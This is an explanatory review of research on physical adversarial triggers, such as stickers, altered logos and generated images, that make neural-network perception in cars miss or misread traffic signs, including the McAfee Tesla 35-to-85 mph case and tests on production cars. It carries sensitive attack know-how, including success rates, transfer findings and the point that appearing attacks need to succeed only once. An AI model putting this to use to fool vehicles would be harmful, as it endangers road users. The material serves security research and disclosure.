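# Physical-world triggers that exploit learned shortcuts in autonomous vehicles

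## How does a car read the road, and what is a learned shortcut?

Cars that steer, brake or drive by themselves depend on software that turns sensor data into a description of the road, including where the lanes run, which signs apply and who else is there. Engineers call this perception, and neural networks now do most of it. A physical trigger is an object, mark or light in the scene that makes perception go wrong, for example by making the software report a sign that does not exist or miss one that does. Triggers can be deliberate or accidental.

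Research on deliberate triggers for vehicles is about a decade old. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) trace it to a 2017 paper which concluded that there was "no need to worry" about such attacks on object detection in autonomous vehicles. Two papers demonstrated working attacks in the physical world in 2018. The survey lists 53 papers published by the end of 2021, 48 of which presented new attacks. More than 86% of the work concerned perception, mostly cameras, and none concerned the later stages that decide where the car goes, even though the effect of a perception error on the car depends on those stages.

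### One frame, from lens to brake

As a car approaches a stop sign, a camera behind the windscreen takes a picture, which the computer receives as a grid of numbers. A neural network called an object detector processes the grid and outputs a set of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. One-stage detectors such as YOLO locate and classify objects in a single pass. They tend to be faster but less accurate than two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which pick out candidate regions before classifying them. The confidence score looks like a probability but isn't one. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the supplier Bosch point out that the usual calculation assumes a closed list of classes, whereas a road can contain anything.

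The car rarely acts on a single frame. An object can drop in and out of the detector's output within a second, even when the scene has barely changed. So a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, predicts where each object should appear next, and keeps an object on its list through a few missed detections. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, typically radar, which uses radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Localization works out where the car is, often using a stored map. Prediction estimates where other road users are heading, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

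An error can become harmless at several points along this chain. A detector that misses a distant object may still detect it later, with plenty of time for the car to respond. A misread sign may also do no harm. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different one that also requires the car to stop.

Tracking keeps many detection errors from affecting how the car drives. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate above 98% to affect the tracker's output, which no technique of the time could achieve. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed copies of published stop-sign attacks on a real road, measured how often four detectors missed the sign, and fed those miss rates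 into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign 71% of the time. The simulated car still never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because the tracker was already following the sign before the car had to brake.

The zero result offers little reassurance because it reflects only the attacks people had built by then. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack with the whole vehicle in mind, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker can also target the tracker itself, with a success rate near 100% on recorded driving footage, compared with at most 25% for attacks on detection alone.

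Memory can also preserve a mistake. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds of losing it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that commercial cars can keep a detected sign and its position in memory until the car has passed it, however long that takes. They named this spatial memorization. An appearing attack, which makes the system detect a sign or object that is not there, therefore needs to succeed only once, while a hiding attack, which stops the system from detecting a real one, must succeed at every moment when a detection could occur.

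The design that protects the car against missing a sign also makes a false sign harder to discard. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system gets ten independent looks at a spot and that an attack has a 50% chance of fooling it each time. The chance of hiding a sign throughout is $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand. The chance of making a false sign appear at least once is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, about 999 in a thousand. Successive video frames are not independent, so the real gap will differ, but the fuller model in the 2024 study also yields gaps of more than 90 percentage points.

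Little after perception can catch an error, because the planner and controller work from the description they receive and have no separate view of the road. Other sensors can reveal a camera error about whether something solid is ahead, but radar and lidar do not normally supply the number printed on a speed limit sign, so the map is the only check on it. Some newer designs replace the separate stages with one end-to-end network that goes from sensor data to driving decisions, which leaves fewer places to insert a check. In 2022 Shen and colleagues described such designs as demonstrations. By August 2026 whether to use them commercially was an open question, and the robotaxi company Waymo was arguing publicly that a purely end-to-end system is not safe enough.

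### Who is there to catch the mistake

The last safeguard in many cars is a person, and the standard scale of driving automation is based on what that person must do. The scale, maintained by the engineering society SAE International, has six levels. At level 0, the car may give warnings but does not drive. At level 1, it controls either steering or speed, using features such as automated lane centering or adaptive cruise control, and at level 2 it controls both. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Systems at level 3 and above are automated driving systems, which nobody has to supervise within their operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they were designed for. A level 3 system can still prompt a driver to take over. A level 4 system needs no driver inside its domain, and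 a level 5 system would have no limits on its domain.

The same misread sign can thus have different consequences. In a car with driver assistance, it may put a wrong number on the dashboard, which an attentive driver ignores, or it may change the car's speed before the driver reacts. In a robotaxi, no one can overrule the error. Results from one kind of product don't apply to the other without further evidence.

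Cars also differ in their hardware, though driver assistance relies heavily on the forward camera. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of windscreen cameras that read traffic signs for at least 13 of the 15 car brands that sold best in the United States in 2023. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, November 2026) reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine many types of sensor. It adds that vehicles of both designs still fail to recognise unusual scenarios reliably.

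The split between camera-only and multi-sensor cars is sharper for robotaxis because the stakes are higher. The Chinese finance site 中财网 reported in *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠* (2026) that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 American cities in September 2026, all with cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla was then still testing its robotaxi service and preparing the Cybercab, a camera-only car with no steering wheel or pedals.

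### Learned shortcuts

Detectors can fail on signs that a child can read, in large part because of how networks learn. Engineers show a network many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, rather than writing a rule for recognising a stop sign. The network can end up with any rule that produces the right answers for those pictures.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions. It had learned to classify the pictures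 by where the shapes were rather than by what they looked like.

At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data shows that shape is the intended rule, though a person would assume it is.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new examples of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule would still work. A shortcut relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer right. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a rule fits the training data but fails on new examples of the same kind.

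The usual test, in which developers set aside part of their own data and measure accuracy on it, cannot detect a shortcut. Abrecht and colleagues describe a related problem, underspecification, in which two networks can score the same but have completely different weaknesses. Collecting more data is of limited help, because large datasets contain systematic regularities too. Training also favours easy cues, since under the most common training objective a network learns little more once a simple predictor works. Image networks, for example, rely strongly on texture, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

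### Adversarial examples, and how researchers test them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Classically, the change is too small for a person to notice. In the usual formal statement, given by Yan and Yin (2025) in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, the attacker starts from an image $x_0$ and looks for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that the model misclassifies, subject to $\|\tilde{x} - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon$, where the left-hand side measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. A sticker on a sign exceeds the small limit, since people can easily see it, but it still counts as adversarial because of its purpose and effect.

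In a white-box test, the researcher knows the target model's internals and can calculate which changes to the input will cause the largest errors. A black-box test is done without that knowledge, and the researcher may see only the model's outputs. A trigger transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. Car makers keep their software closed, so most tests of physical triggers on commercial vehicles are black-box transfer tests, in which researchers develop the trigger on a public model and then check whether it works on the car.

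Adversarial examples can transfer between networks, which is odd because an example that exploited a chance feature of one network's weights should not fool a separately trained network.

### Are the patterns real?

In an influential paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice or use, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything predictive.

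"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful and robust features for a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst change $\delta$ an attacker is allowed to make, $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)] \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training takes only usefulness into account.

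In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and altered each one imperceptibly so that a trained network assigned it to another class. They then relabelled the picture with that wrong class. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat" or a ship marked "frog". A new network trained only on these pictures scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, where guessing would give about 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. A network trained on a harder version, in which the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong class, still reached 43.7%. The networks can only have learned this from the alterations, so the alterations must have carried real information about what cats and frogs look like in photographs.

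This explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Networks trained on similar pictures learn similar non-robust features, so a change that flips a feature in one tends to flip it in another. The types of network that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for a different network.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that this accounts for every adversarial example, and they cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who had built some that exploit no such features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) treat these exceptions as a separate category. They compared the attacked network with four copies trained in the same way from different random starting points. An altered picture that also changes the copies' answers has probably disturbed a feature of the data.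 One that leaves the copies unaffected exploits a flaw peculiar to the attacked network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug. Bugs were fragile. After mild crops, rotations and colour shifts, the attacked network went back to the correct answer for about 86% of the pictures built to fool it alone, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label. Very weak attacks produced many bugs, and stronger ones mostly exploited features.

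If that pattern extends to stickers and paint, physical triggers that work should mostly be of the feature kind, since they must survive changes of angle, distance and light. But this is an extrapolation, because Crawford and colleagues tested small digital changes to small pictures.

Others doubt that non-robust features are real features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that they are of little use to networks trained without labels, and suggest calling them shortcuts of one style of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network represents features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition, and an attacker can add up many small overlaps into one large error. In toy models, more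 overlap made networks more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether such training reduced overlap. They also state that the field has no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples, and nothing published since has settled it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared standard networks with networks trained to resist attack, using the 50,000 unaltered validation images from ImageNet. The standard network was wrong and the resistant one right on 4.3% to 5.0% of the images. They attribute these errors to non-robust patterns that happen to point to the wrong class. That share probably overestimates the effect, since any two imperfect networks will disagree on some images. The better evidence is that filtering out fine detail corrected about 32% of these errors in the network they studied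 most closely. Brittle cues therefore seem to mislead networks even without an attacker, which matters for a car because it encounters far more accidental marks than hostile ones.

### When "shortcut" is a fair name

A driving system's strange failure is due to a shortcut only if the network relied on a cue that matched the right answer in training but not on the road. Showing this takes a test that separates the cue from the right answer, as moving the stars did. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say only that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be attributed to shortcuts.

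The term "learned shortcut" is reasonable for a crafted pattern on a sign if the pattern also fools separately trained models, because shared errors suggest a shared cue in the data. If the pattern fools only one model, it may be only a bug in Crawford's sense.

Mistaking a flat picture of a pedestrian for a solid person is different from relying on a learned shortcut. The network has recognised a pedestrian from the features that people would use, and in a sense it is right, since the picture does show one. The system lacked a reliable check for depth. A detector that relied less on odd textures would make the same mistake. Treating whatever looks like a person as a real one counts as a shortcut only if the definition is stretched.

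Engineers want a network to continue a lane line where the paint has worn away, because worn paint is common on many roads. This useful ability can cause an error when a stray mark leads the network to complete a line that was never there. It would be fair to call this a shortcut if tests showed that the network followed the paint and ignored the kerb, the road edge and the traffic ahead.

Anyone can run such tests on research models. An outside team can't inspect the training data or retrain the network of a commercial car, so it can show that a trigger works but usually has to guess why. ISO 21448, the safety standard for systems that work as built but are not good enough, uses a more neutral term, "triggering condition", for whatever in the scene sets off the failure.

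## Can stickers make a neural network miss or misread a stop sign?

Stickers can make a neural network miss or misread a stop sign, at least when the network is a research model. In the best-known demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), stickers on a real stop sign made a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The researchers tested two networks they had built themselves. No self-driving car was involved, although people often say the stickers fooled one. Later groups got more convincing results against harder targets, but most still measured a network's output rather than a vehicle's behavior.

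### Two classifiers and a phone

Both networks were classifiers, which only have to label a picture already known to show a sign. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 common American signs from a public dataset, labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German benchmark in which the researchers had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, scored 95.7%. The tests were white-box, meaning the researchers had access to each network's internals and could design alterations specifically to fool it.

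The researchers first photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. Their success rate counts only the views in which the network reads the clean sign correctly. If there are $N$ such views, and the network reads the altered sign as the one the attacker wanted in $K$ of them, the rate is $K/N$. LISA-CNN read a stop sign with one set of stickers as a speed limit sign in 10 of the 15 views, and with another set in all 15. GTSRB-CNN read a stop sign with stickers as a speed limit sign in 12 of 15.

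The stickers that fooled the network in all 15 views sometimes did so narrowly. In four views, the network's confidence in the speed limit label was below 0.5, and in one of those it was 0.37, compared with 0.31 for "stop". A system that rejected uncertain readings would have discarded those four, but it still would not have recognized the stop sign.

For the second test, the researchers filmed the sign with a phone fixed in a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 mph, then tested the networks on every tenth frame. LISA-CNN classified the stickered sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of these frames, and GTSRB-CNN did so in 87.5%. A person had cropped each frame to the sign beforehand. With partly random crops, the rates fell to 70% and 60% respectively, but the networks still misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time.

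In the experiment, a person drove the car, which carried a phone, and the networks had no connection to its brakes. The paper says that an attack which passes both tests is "likely to be successful in commonly experienced physical conditions for cars". A review of the field, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), went further and said that the sign "can confuse an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint", which nobody had tested. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) summarises the result more carefully, saying that the stickers changed a classifier's answer but that standard detectors still recognised the sign.

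### From a cropped sign to a whole street

A car's camera captures the whole street, so an object detector has to find the sign in the image. A detector is harder to fool than a network that is given cropped signs, because of how it searches.

YOLO v2, a popular object detector at the time, divides the image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, for a total of 1,805. A trigger hides a stop sign only if it keeps the stop-sign score below the detector's threshold in every box. As the car approaches, the sign gets larger and moves across the image, so the cells responsible for detecting it keep changing. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which stickers don't change.

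A group at the University of Illinois thought these difficulties might make such attacks unworkable. Their first paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), opened the field by arguing that an alteration works only from a narrow range of distances and angles, whereas a moving car sees a sign from many. The car could take a running majority vote over recent frames and ignore the few it misread.

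The researchers printed altered stop signs and photographed them from two distances. With one kind of attack, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as clean ones from close up, and 96% as often from three times as far. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because YOLO detected only 28% of the clean prints at that distance, so the attack had few detections to prevent. The researchers also printed larger altered signs, still smaller than real ones, and drove a car towards them with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO running on board. YOLO classified one sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in the rest.

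Lu and colleagues admitted that their method of attacking a detector was not ideal, and they left open whether anyone could make an alteration that worked from most viewpoints. Such an alteration would reveal a good deal about how networks represent patterns, but if nobody could make one, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), the Illinois group ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' original photographs and videos of stickered stop signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group suspected that the earlier result depended on cropping. Cutting each picture tightly around the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of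 distance and slant, which the stickers were supposed to survive. A real detector places its boxes loosely, so the pattern would land in a slightly different position each time.

The argument about cropping is good, but the experiment could not prove it. The stickers had been designed for two classifiers, and the detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, were different networks trained on different pictures. The attack may have failed because detectors are hard to fool, or just because these stickers didn't transfer to other networks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing an attack designed for a detector.

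### Detectors turn out to be vulnerable

Two months later, the sceptics themselves produced the first such attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) altered stop signs to fool Faster R-CNN. The alterations worked well in edited video, but two of the three printed designs had little effect, and the detector found one of those two more often than it found an ordinary sign nearby. The third, by far the most drastically altered, was detected in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the ordinary sign. Because the ordinary signs were smaller, they were probably harder to detect, so the comparison may understate the effect. Changes confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

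In spring 2018, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues reported a much clearer result against the same type of detector, Faster R-CNN, in *ShapeShifter*. They drove slowly through a car park towards an altered stop sign with a real one beside it. The detector found the real sign in every frame. In one 405-frame video, it recognised the altered sign once, mistook it for a person 190 times and found nothing there in the other 214 frames. It never recognised two other altered designs as stop signs, in videos of 445 and 367 frames.

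That result refuted the claim that changes in distance and angle would always protect a detector, but it did not show that one sign could fool many systems. Chen and colleagues tested their signs on seven other detectors, and for one design, six of the seven recognised the stop sign in all 15 test photographs. Fainter versions of the signs worked poorly even against the detector they were made for. The researchers also doubted that a safety-critical product would use a general-purpose detector like theirs, since a car has little need to detect objects such as sports balls.

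The group behind the original stickers also responded to the sceptics, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). Their first alterations stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as the sceptics would have predicted. They then designed alterations to withstand that movement and filmed the results. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. The alterations targeted YOLO v2, and Faster R-CNN was a black-box test of whether they would transfer to another detector.

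| Alteration and setting | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Full printed sign, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Full printed sign, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Both detectors had their lowest miss rates with stickers outdoors, the case closest to the popular story. Even these rates include any frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. In a first attempt to make a detector see signs that weren't there, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a wall or cupboard, and YOLO reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They said that they had tested a detector in isolation and that the effect on a complete driving system was an open question.

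Range was another limit. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) noted that a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, but the earlier attack they used for comparison worked only up to 12 metres. Their own hiding and appearing attacks worked from 1 to 25 metres and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Outdoors, the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against YOLO v3 and more than 78% against Faster R-CNN.

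The Illinois group was therefore right about the original stickers, and that fooling a detector takes much larger changes than fooling a classifier, but it was wrong to expect changes of viewpoint to defeat every pattern. Nobody in this exchange settled whether, as the group also argued, a vehicle can combine many frames and so cope with a detector that fails on most of them.

### Logos that read as signs

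An attacker can also make a recognition system misread other objects as traffic signs. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) did this by altering logos and blank round signs. Their system first searched each frame for circular shapes, then labelled them using a classifier trained on German traffic signs.

Such a system often detects harmless circles. The classifier tends to give them low-confidence labels that change from frame to frame, so the system can discard any label that is weak or unstable. In the researchers' test, the classifier labelled an ordinary logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59. After they altered the logo, the classifier labelled it "stop" with a confidence of 1.0, and it kept doing so as the view changed.

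The weakness here is using confidence as a filter. This classifier could only label pictures as traffic signs, so a picture with no sign in it could still get high confidence if it fitted one sign much better than the others.

The abstract reports a success rate above 95% "in the physical as well as virtual settings". In the drive-by test, the rate was 95.24% for the signs built up from blanks but only 56.60% for the altered logos, which are more worrying because logos are so common. Both percentages cover only the frames in which the first stage had found a circle to classify. Sitawarin and colleagues tested two samples of each kind on a system they built themselves.

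For years, research stayed close to the original sticker paper. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) lists 19 attacks published between 2017 and 2023. Eleven targeted only classifiers, and all of these used one or both datasets from the original sticker paper. The attacks on detectors mostly used general-purpose models. COCO, the standard training dataset for these models, has a category for stop signs but none for other traffic signs, which partly explains why stop signs appear so often in this research.

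### Generated images that detectors take for signs

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a stronger version of an earlier attack that uses harmless-looking pictures to fool sign detectors. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, they used a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, to make images that people would take for street art or advertising but that detectors take for a stop sign or a 5 km/h speed limit sign.

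An appearing attack of this sort is meaningful only if people do not see a traffic sign in it. Otherwise it shows only that a detector recognises pictures of signs. In a user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants took images from an earlier method, NDD, for real traffic signs. Across eight detectors, NDD images that included the word "STOP" succeeded 45.8% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those without it.

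The new images did much better. The researchers filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light, and the detector reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames on average. The rate for the speed limit image stayed between 96.6% and 98.8% in sun, under cloud and at night. The rate for the stop sign image fell from 85.4% in sun to 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

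The attack's transfer to other detectors was the larger advance. Ma and colleagues made the images with one detector, YOLO v5, and then tested them on others. In sunlight and seen head-on, the stop sign image fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. An older attack that they tested in simulation fooled the detector it was designed for 98.6% of the time, but most others less than 7% of the time. The new attack's broad transfer suggests that the detectors share a learned shortcut. But they had all learned stop signs from the same image dataset, so the shortcut may be specific to that dataset.

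The researchers also report a 97% success rate when they tested the images on production cars from two brands. The target was traffic sign recognition, a driver-assistance function whose software they could not inspect. In a simulated driving system, the images caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks never caused one.

These success rates can depend heavily on the set-up. Against DETR, a detector of a newer design, the stop sign image succeeded in 99% of frames outdoors. Its success rate was 42% in the simulated comparison, where the researchers pasted attack images onto photographs at random sizes and angles.

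### Altered signs in bad weather

Most of these tests took place in decent light, with nothing else wrong. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of problems in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They put partly hidden and vandalised stop signs into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, varied the weather and the height of the sun, and ran five current detectors on the images. They used footage from a real test vehicle as a rougher check.

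Their yardstick was whether the detectors recognised the sign while the car could still stop. For a speed of $s$ km/h, a reaction time of $r$ seconds and a road with friction $f$, they calculate the stopping distance in metres as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}.$$

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, the total stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. The car passes if the average confidence of the five detectors exceeds a set threshold while the sign is still beyond the stopping distance. The spread between the detectors is a rough measure of uncertainty, since models that disagree cannot all be right.

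Poor light, from fog or a low sun, had the largest effect. Obstructed signs made the detectors' outputs less stable, and altered signs combined with bad weather were worse. The effects grew with distance, which is a safety problem because a car needs to recognise signs from further away on a wet road.

Bad light can also hinder an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that their attack on detectors failed in poor light or from far away, because the camera lost the fine detail of their alterations and captured only the stop sign's shape, colour and lettering. The night-time drop in Ma and colleagues' stop sign results may have a similar cause. Darkness and fog hide both the sign and the trigger, and researchers have to measure which loss matters more in each case. Vassilev and colleagues also measured more than learned shortcuts. People see less in fog too, and a detector that misses a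 half-hidden sign in fog may simply lack the information to recognise it.

### What a share of frames can tell

Nearly all the rates above are shares of video frames or photographs, but they are not directly comparable because the studies differed in which images they counted. The original sticker study counted only views in which the network could read the clean sign. *Rogue Signs* counted only frames in which its first stage had found something. The 2018 study of YOLO v2 counted every frame.

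The share of frames in which the detector fails also doesn't show when those failures happen. Suppose a car drives towards a stop sign at 30 mph and its camera takes 30 pictures a second, which gives about 134 frames over the last 60 metres. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of them, the detector still sees it in about 13. The attack's success rate is the same whether those are the first 13 frames or the last 13. If they are the first, the car detects the sign with more than twice the distance it needs to stop on a dry road, but if they are the last, it has less than 6 metres left.

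By this standard, some published tests cover the wrong part of the approach. Eykholt and colleagues began filming 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign. At 30 mph, a car that had not detected the sign by then could not stop in time, and one that had would already be braking. Their videos show that the alteration works at close range, but not whether the car would have detected the sign in time.

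The rate also doesn't account for what the rest of the system does with the detections. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a paper on ways to spot such attacks, reports that tracking objects across frames makes an attack harder but not impossible. In the simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues, tracking kept the car from running the stop sign.

Hiding and appearing attacks need to be judged differently. Outdoors, stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of frames, but the detector still saw it in the other 84 of 230. At night, the generated stop sign image worked in only 47.8% of frames, yet Ma and colleagues argue that this could amount to complete success against a commercial car, because such cars can remember a sign once they have detected it. In a car with that kind of memory, the stickers would be more likely to fail than the generated image, despite their higher success rate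 per frame.

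## Do sign attacks work on cars that people can buy?

Researchers have fooled the traffic sign recognition systems of several production cars, but in the largest published test most attacks failed on most of the cars. Making a car detect a sign that isn't there seems far easier than keeping it from detecting a real one. These systems all assist a human driver, so the results don't cover driverless vehicles.

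### One car on a desert test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) described what they believed was the first successful attack on a commercial sign reader in realistic driving. The team, from the car electronics supplier Harman International, put altered and ordinary speed limit signs around a test track in the Negev desert. They drove a production car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, at different times of day and in different lane positions, and read the system's output from the car's internal data network. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems of the time could not recognise any others, which also meant that the well-known stop-sign attacks had few commercial targets.

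An altered sign had one of four results: the car read it correctly, misread it as the speed the researchers had chosen, or ignored it, or the car's sign reader froze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted misreadings and freezes as successful attacks. They counted ignored signs as failures because they considered ignoring an altered sign a valid way to deal with it. Hiding attacks are meant to make the car ignore a sign, so a study of them would have counted those results as successes.

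About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. But these signs were the best candidates from about 1,500 designs. The team screened the designs in the laboratory, then picked by hand from those that did well. They had first estimated that fewer than 5% would transfer to the car.

It is unknown why the signs worked. Morgulis and colleagues did not name the car, had no access to its software, and reported no reply from its maker. The freeze disabled the function completely, but it may have had nothing to do with a learned shortcut, since ordinary software can also hang on unexpected input. The researchers recorded only the sign reader's output, so their results don't show how the car would have responded to a wrong speed limit.

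### A Tesla that read 35 as 85

Researchers at the security company McAfee made a Tesla speed up by altering a 35 mph sign. The car's camera read the sign as 85 mph, and its adaptive cruise control began to accelerate towards that speed. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the 18 months of work, which ended with tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware, with a camera system from Mobileye built around its EyeQ3 chip.

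The commercial camera was easier to fool than the classifier that the researchers had built for practice. Only an elaborate alteration fooled their classifier, but the car misread a sign with a change so slight that many people who saw the sign didn't notice it.

According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), the researchers tested the Model X 125 times over four days with several kinds of alteration. In the 43 runs with the main alteration, the camera read the sign as 85 mph 25 times (58%). The cruise control adopted the wrong speed after every misreading. A driver still had to switch the cruise control on, and in the published video the driver braked at about 50 mph. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, points out that the cruise control also responded to the car in front, so a false limit should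 not have sent the Tesla into stopped traffic.

McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published its findings in February 2020. Both companies expressed interest, but neither announced plans to fix the existing cars. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports that Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye told the magazine that the altered sign would fool a person too and that it did not consider this an attack. It also said it had not designed the camera for autonomous driving, which would also use other sources such as crowdsourced maps.

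Mobileye's point about human readers affects whether this error counts as a learned shortcut. If drivers would also read the sign as 85, the camera made the same mistake people would, and "learned shortcut" would be the wrong name for it. McAfee observed that people overlooked the alteration, but someone can overlook it and still misread the number, so settling the question would require testing what drivers read at a glance. Even drivers who misread the digit might doubt an 85 mph limit on a road where 35 is normal, but the Tesla did not reject the number as implausible.

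The affected hardware was already old when McAfee published. Tesla had fitted the EyeQ3 to its cars from September 2014 to October 2016, and Stumpf estimated that around 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable. Their owners could not easily upgrade them. Tesla's newest cars had no Mobileye camera and did not appear to read traffic signs. McAfee also tried a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, and the alteration did not appear to fool it, though the team called this testing "very limited". Other makers, including Audi, Mazda and Nissan, had also used the EyeQ3, and Stumpf knew of no similar test on their cars.

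### Four cars and thirty combinations

A demonstration on one car can show that an attack is possible, but not how often such attacks work. Wang and colleagues, who discovered spatial memorization, set out to measure this on several cars. They focused on hiding attacks because a hidden sign defeats the purpose of a sign reader.

Wang and colleagues looked for published hiding attacks that had transferred from one model to another in the physical world, and found three: the 2018 sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wei Jia and colleagues, 2022), which had reported success against one unnamed commercial car. None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks after consulting the original researchers. On research detectors, two of the rebuilt attacks performed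 about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt version of Zhao's did better, at 84.5% compared with 60.5% for the original. Wang and colleagues made each attack with two surrogates, which are public detectors that stand in for the car's unknown software.

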